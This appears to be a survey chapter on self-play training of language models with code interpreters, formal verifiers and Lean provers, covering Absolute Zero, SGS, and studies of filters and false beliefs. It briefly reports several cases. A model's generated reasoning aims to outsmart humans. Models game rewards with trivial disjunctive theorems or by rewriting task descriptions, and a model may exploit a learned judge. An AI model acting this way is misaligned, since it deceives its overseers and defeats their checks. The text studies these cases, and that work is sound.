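Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model write and solve small Python problems. Each problem starts from a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. Suppose the program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list, so that [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 20. Hiding different parts gives three types of task:

| Task | The model sees | The model must find | How the interpreter checks it |
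|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [1, 2, 3, 4] | The output, 20 | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and 20 | An input, such as [4, 2] | Runs the program on that input |
| Induction | Some input–output pairs and a short description | A program | Runs it on further pairs that the model didn't see |

The model writes the programs and inputs, and the interpreter supplies the outputs. A program enters the pool only if it runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages, and gives the same output twice in a row. The pool began with a single program, which returns its input unchanged.

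A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The reward for writing a problem depends on the share $s$ of attempts that solve it:

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing. R-Zero also rewards difficulty, but it has to estimate difficulty from votes, while $s$ is based on the number of correct answers. If problem B from the earlier example were a Python task, the interpreter would reject the five matching wrong answers and accept the two correct ones.

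The table compares the resulting model, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), with models that other teams trained by reinforcement learning on curated problems. The programming score is an average over three benchmarks, the mathematics score is an average over six, and the last column is the mean of these two scores.

| Model | Started from | Curated problems | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
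| AZR | Qwen2.5-7B | None | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500, mathematics | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| ORZ | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000, mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| AZR | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000, code | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| CodeR1-12k | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12,000, code | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasize that AZR beat the best earlier model, ORZ, by 1.8 points overall, but this compares the Coder version of AZR with an ORZ model that started from a different base. When both started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, ORZ was ahead by the same 1.8 points. AZR's result is still impressive because it came this close without any curated problems.

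The gain in mathematics is harder to interpret, since AZR never trained on mathematics problems. Its score rose by 10.9 points when it started from the plain model and by 15.2 when it started from the Coder model. But Qwen2.5 models also improve at mathematics when trained with random rewards, so some of the gain may come from better formatting or from behavior learned in pretraining. On Llama-3.1-8B, AZR gained only 3.2 points overall, compared with 4.5 for training on curated mathematics problems.

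Larger Coder models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7B and 13.2 for the 14B. On tasks like those in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps, by which time the smallest had levelled off. Training the plain 7B model to write problems, rather than only prompting it to, added 1.4 points.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that this kind of self-play still needs human oversight. The Llama version once generated reasoning in which the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

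### Checking the problem and checking the answer

Absolute Zero uses the interpreter both to filter problems entering the pool and to reward solutions. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested these two uses separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs it had written, and did the same in a tiny artificial language whose programs always return a single whole number. They turned the problem filter on or off, and based the reward on either the interpreter or agreement among 16 samples.

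| Language | Reward from | Before training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Interpreter | 14% | 71% | Under 1% |
| Python | Agreement | 14% | 67% | Under 1% |
| Artificial | Interpreter | 53% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Artificial | Agreement | 53% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

In Python, checking the problems mattered far more than checking the answers. Without a filter on the problems, the pool filled with programs whose output depends on chance or on how Python displays a number. Rewards from the interpreter couldn't help, because these programs had no stable answer to learn. In the artificial language, every valid program has one answer, so training on the interpreter's rewards didn't collapse even without the filter.

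As the filter let through more faulty programs, test accuracy gave little warning before it collapsed. When 5% of the faulty programs got through, the gap between agreement and real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed. It was still 65% when 20% got through, but only 0.4% when 40% did.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep self-play stable, whatever the reward. This can't be true of majority-vote training in general, because SRT collapsed on DAPO, a curated set of problems with known answers. Self-play may have stayed stable in Pu and colleagues' experiment partly because the pool of programs nearly stopped growing. Late in training, fewer than 1% of new programs entered the pool, so the model mostly practised on old ones, and He and colleagues had found that majority-vote training is stable on small sets.

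This also shows that checked problems can run out. Accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while new problems kept arriving, then more slowly until about step 440, when it stopped rising. Loosening the filter didn't help, even after 150 stable steps. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time.

### From tests to proofs

Formal verification proves that a program meets a specification, a mathematical statement of which inputs are allowed and what the output must be. The proof covers every allowed input, while running the program checks only the inputs tried. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used formal verification to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to write verified Rust programs.

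Training starts with 274 specifications. In each iteration, the model tries to write a program and a proof for every specification, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on at most one verified solution to each. The model then writes new specifications. Its prompt contains earlier specifications, labeled from "easy" to "impossible" by how often the model had solved them, and a target difficulty for the new one.

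Wilf and colleagues compared this with rejection sampling on the original 274 specifications alone. On MBPP, a separate set of programming problems, the new specifications raised pass@1 from 11.0% to 25.3% and pass@10 from 31.2% to 41.5%. On HumanEval, they raised pass@1 from 11.0% to 16.2%. The higher pass@10 on MBPP suggests that the model learned to solve additional problems, not just to solve familiar ones more reliably. Performance also rose with more generated specifications and more iterations.

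The verifier never accepts a program that breaks its specification, but it sometimes rejects a correct one because it can't complete the proof. Wilf and colleagues therefore used rejection sampling, which leaves wrongly rejected programs out of the training data. GRPO would train the model against them, much as JURY-RL penalizes a correct answer that its prover can't confirm.

### Self-guided theorem proving

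Most self-play systems choose new problems by difficulty alone. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, instead had a model write problems that might help it prove particular theorems. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), starts with a fixed set of theorems in Lean and gives copies of one model three roles. In each round:

1. For every theorem that is still unsolved, the Conjecturer writes an easier theorem that might help to prove it.
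2. The Solver makes eight attempts at each original and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Solver trains on the valid proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half its attempts.
4. The Guide scores each new theorem, and the Conjecturer trains with a reward based on this score and on the Solver's success.

For example, given an unsolved theorem about side lengths, the Conjecturer wrote a related theorem that assumed a particular order of the sides. Proving the original theorem by cases requires this kind of assumption.

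The Guide rates three things. Relevance to the unsolved theorem runs from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. The score is

$$\rho=\max\big(0,\;\text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\big),$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 always gives a score of 0. If the Solver succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts, the Conjecturer's reward is $(1-s)\,\rho$. It is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch.

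Suppose a new theorem has relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant assumptions, and the Solver proves it in two of eight attempts. The Guide's score is 6 and the reward is 4.5. If the conclusion were instead a string of unrelated alternatives joined by "or", Lean would still accept the proof, but the complexity rating would be at least 3 and the reward would be 0.

SGS needs no written proofs, but it does rely on outside help. The researchers wrote the scoring rubric by hand. They did a long test run, looked for flaws in the generated theorems, and changed the Guide's instructions to penalize them. The Guide also needed 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to learn the right output format.

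### Results of the long run

The main run used 3,323 theorems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that DeepSeek had already trained extensively on Lean. The run lasted more than 230 rounds and produced over 6 billion tokens. R-Zero, by comparison, peaked after about three iterations.

Bailey and colleagues compared SGS with the best of three reinforcement learning methods that trained only on the fixed set of theorems. After about 4 million attempts, this baseline had solved 59.5% of the 3,323 theorems, leaving 1,346 unsolved. SGS solved nearly 10% of those 1,346 after 8 million attempts. Because SGS had about twice as many attempts, this result alone doesn't show that it is better.

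To compare the methods in the long run, the team fitted a curve to the share of theorems solved after $C$ attempts:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the share solved at the start, $A$ is the limit the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of attempts at which half the total gain has occurred, and $B$ sets the steepness. The fitted limit for SGS was 67.1%, 7% higher than the baseline's. SGS passed the baseline's limit in fewer than 80 rounds, so the baseline's shorter run probably doesn't explain the difference. The curve also predicts that SGS will level off with about a third of the theorems unsolved.

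After about 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the larger model had only four attempts per theorem, while the smaller one had about 1,600 at each theorem it kept failing to prove. All these results are on the training theorems, so they show that SGS can find proofs for a chosen set of theorems but don't measure how much it improves the model on new ones.

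### Without guidance

Removing the Guide lowered the fitted limit from 67.1% to 65.5%. The difference is small, given that the team advises caution about anything under 1.1 points, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. The effect on the theorems was much clearer. Without the Guide, more than 80% of the new theorems eventually had conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original ones, and the new theorems' conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

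The unguided Conjecturer produced more theorems suitable for training, yet the Solver proved fewer of the original theorems. Lean checked every proof, so wrong labels can't be the cause. The Conjecturer's theorems were difficult enough to earn a reward, but training on them did little to improve the Solver.

Two other changes did more damage:

- When the Conjecturer didn't see an unsolved theorem and had no Guide, self-play was no better than training on the fixed set.
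- When the Conjecturer stayed fixed, self-play still beat the fixed set but did worse than the version without a Guide. The Solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems that a fixed Conjecturer writes, which left fewer and fewer to learn from.

The second result matters because AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, used a fixed Gemini model to write related problems. AlphaProof is one of the few public examples from a leading laboratory. As Chen and colleagues note in their survey, outsiders can see only the practices that labs choose to publish.

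The Solver's training method can also stop self-play from working. When the Solver was trained with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, its output quickly became less varied, and it proved most theorems either every time or never. The Conjecturer earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone.

### Easier problems instead of revealed answers

When a model can't solve a problem, STaR gives it the answer and has it generate reasoning that leads there, while SGS leaves the problem unchanged and gives the model easier ones to practise on. In Lean there is no short answer to reveal, because the theorem already states what the model has to prove and only the proof is missing.

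The main weakness of STaR's hints is that a model can invent an argument for an answer it already knows. Practising on easier theorems avoids this because the Solver gets no hint and Lean checks every step, so a lucky guess can't enter the training set. STaR's hints also added very few usable problems on GSM8K. SGS solved about 130 theorems that the baseline couldn't, but only after millions of attempts. It also can't help if the Conjecturer fails to find an easier, relevant theorem.

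Some evidence suggests that the easier theorems helped the Solver prove the harder ones. Among the last 300 theorems that SGS solved, the Solver trained on more related theorems as it came closer to solving the original. This may be because the improving Solver could by then prove more theorems of every kind, but the comparison with unrelated theorems also suggests that the easier theorems helped.

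### Can the supply of useful theorems keep growing?

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) work out when self-play could keep expanding the set of theorems a model can prove. They treat theorems as points in a network and connect two if every model of a given type has nearly the same chance of proving each. The conjecturer moves at random from theorems the model has trained on to their neighbours.

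For a set of theorems $A$, let $\deg(A)$ be the number of connections at each theorem, added up over the set, and $|\partial A|$ the number of connections that lead out of the set. The main condition is that some constant $\kappa$ satisfies

$$\kappa\,|\partial A|\ge \deg(A)$$

for every finite set $A$. In other words, a fixed share of the connections must always lead to theorems outside the set, however large it becomes. If this holds, along with some assumptions about how well the model learns, the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of iterations.

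An infinite tree in which each theorem has three neighbours meets the condition, because more than a third of the connections from any finite group of theorems lead outside the group. A single long chain doesn't meet it, since a stretch of 1,000 theorems has only two connections leading out, the same as a stretch of ten.

No one knows which of these is closer to real mathematics. Even exponential growth might not be useful, since a model could prove endless variations on one piece of arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of something the model can prove. If two models can each prove six theorems, the one whose theorems are more spread out has more new theorems within reach. Chen and Li propose a conjecturer that favours this kind of variety. The Guide in SGS has a similar aim and relies on a language model's judgments.

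### When the answer key contains the model's own mistake

A checker can also accept a wrong answer. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) studied this with Qwen3-4B-Base in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*. In each round of training, the model writes tasks, something supplies an answer key, and the model attempts each task eight times. It then trains on the solutions that match the key, using only tasks it solved one to seven times.

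The first experiments used mistakes the model already made about Python. For instance, it often rounded 54.5 to 55, although Python rounds it to 54, and it mishandled division with negative numbers. The table shows how often the model made each mistake on problems designed to expose that mistake, with the range over two runs.

| Source of the answer key | Rounding | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61–62% | 41–42% |
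| Running the program | 4% | 6–10% |
| The model's prediction, kept only if running the program confirms it | 16–19% | 5–17% |
| The model's prediction, unchecked | 42–67% | 23–36% |
| Running the program, but no tasks that expose the mistake | 37–56% | 33–39% |

Running the program corrected both mistakes because the question was what the program would print. On that question, Python is right by definition.

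In the next experiments, the model wrote each task as a description in words and a program to carry it out. Before the loop began, the researchers had fine-tuned the model to treat "at most" as "less than". Suppose the task is to count the prices in the list 4, 9, 16, 20 that are at most 16. The correct answer is 3, but the model's program counts only prices below 16, so running it gives an answer key of 2. The model also answers 2 when it attempts the task from the description alone, so training reinforces the mistake.

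The fine-tuned model was right on only 3–5% of its attempts at such questions. After three rounds with an answer key from its own programs, it was right on 0–3%. When a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning wrote the programs instead, accuracy rose to 23–58% in four runs. The one run that continued for six rounds reached 88%.

The second source worked because the researchers knew the earlier copy didn't misread "at most". Someone with an ordinary model doesn't know which mistakes to look for, and a different model may share some of them. The earlier copy also made its own mistakes on another type of task. Chauhan and colleagues didn't test answer keys from other model families.

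### Errors that survive a correct answer key

A correct answer key doesn't help if the model never gives the correct answer. The researchers had also trained the model to count from zero, so it read "the third smallest" as the fourth smallest. In the first round of one run, the independent programs produced the correct answer key for 395 of 428 such tasks, but only one task passed the filter. After six rounds, the model still made the mistake 96% of the time. STaR and GRPO have the same difficulty with problems the model never solves.

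Training can also replace one mistake with another. After learning that "at most 16" includes 16, the model began to count the next higher price, such as 17, when 16 wasn't in the list. On lists that didn't contain the limit, where the old misreading had given the right answer, the share of attempts that counted too many prices rose from 7% to 46% over six rounds in the longest run. A test that checked only for the original mistake would have shown nearly complete success.

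The training tasks may explain this. Of 10,924 tasks about "at most", only four had a list without the limit, so almost nothing in training could distinguish the correct rule from the new one. When the researchers asked for such lists, the model wrote none in 2,061 tasks. It sometimes changed the description instead, adding that the limit doesn't count, which made the misreading correct. Before fine-tuning, the model did write lists without the limit, but it often changed the description too.

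These were small experiments on one model, and the repetitive fine-tuning examples probably made the missing lists more of a problem. But the weakness applies to any system in which one model writes both the question and the program that answers it. In Absolute Zero, deduction and abduction avoid it because the program is part of the question. Induction is more exposed because the model also writes the description of the program, and nothing checks that the description matches the program.

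### What a checker leaves open

Proof checkers have the same limitation. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. In Lean, a theorem with contradictory assumptions is easy to prove, because anything follows from a contradiction. The checker is right to accept the program and the proof, but the specification and the theorem probably don't state the problems their writers intended.

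Wrongly stated problems are common even when a program translates them from existing ones. Bailey and colleagues took their theorems from a collection of mathematics problems that software had translated into Lean. They first removed every theorem whose negation a prover could prove. Of 5,000 remaining theorems, GPT-5 mini classified 1,677 (about a third) as unprovable, and the team removed those too. Lean accepts no proof of a false theorem, so keeping one in the set does no direct harm, but SGS would keep writing easier versions of an impossible problem.

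A growing number of subjects have a checker. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model write optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest schedule, and uses standard optimization software to find the best value. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) has a model set itself long tasks in a software environment, rewards it for each subtask it completes, and discards any task whose completion the environment can't verify.

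Essays, legal advice and most scientific questions have no comparable test. Bailey and colleagues think learned judges might be good enough in some of these areas, since people also learn from problems they set themselves without checking every answer perfectly. However, a learned judge can share the model's mistakes, and a model that trains against it for long enough may find incorrect answers that the judge accepts. Chen and colleagues add in their survey that even a perfect checker doesn't determine which problems are worth working on. SGS chose problems using unsolved theorems that people had selected and a scoring guide that people had written.
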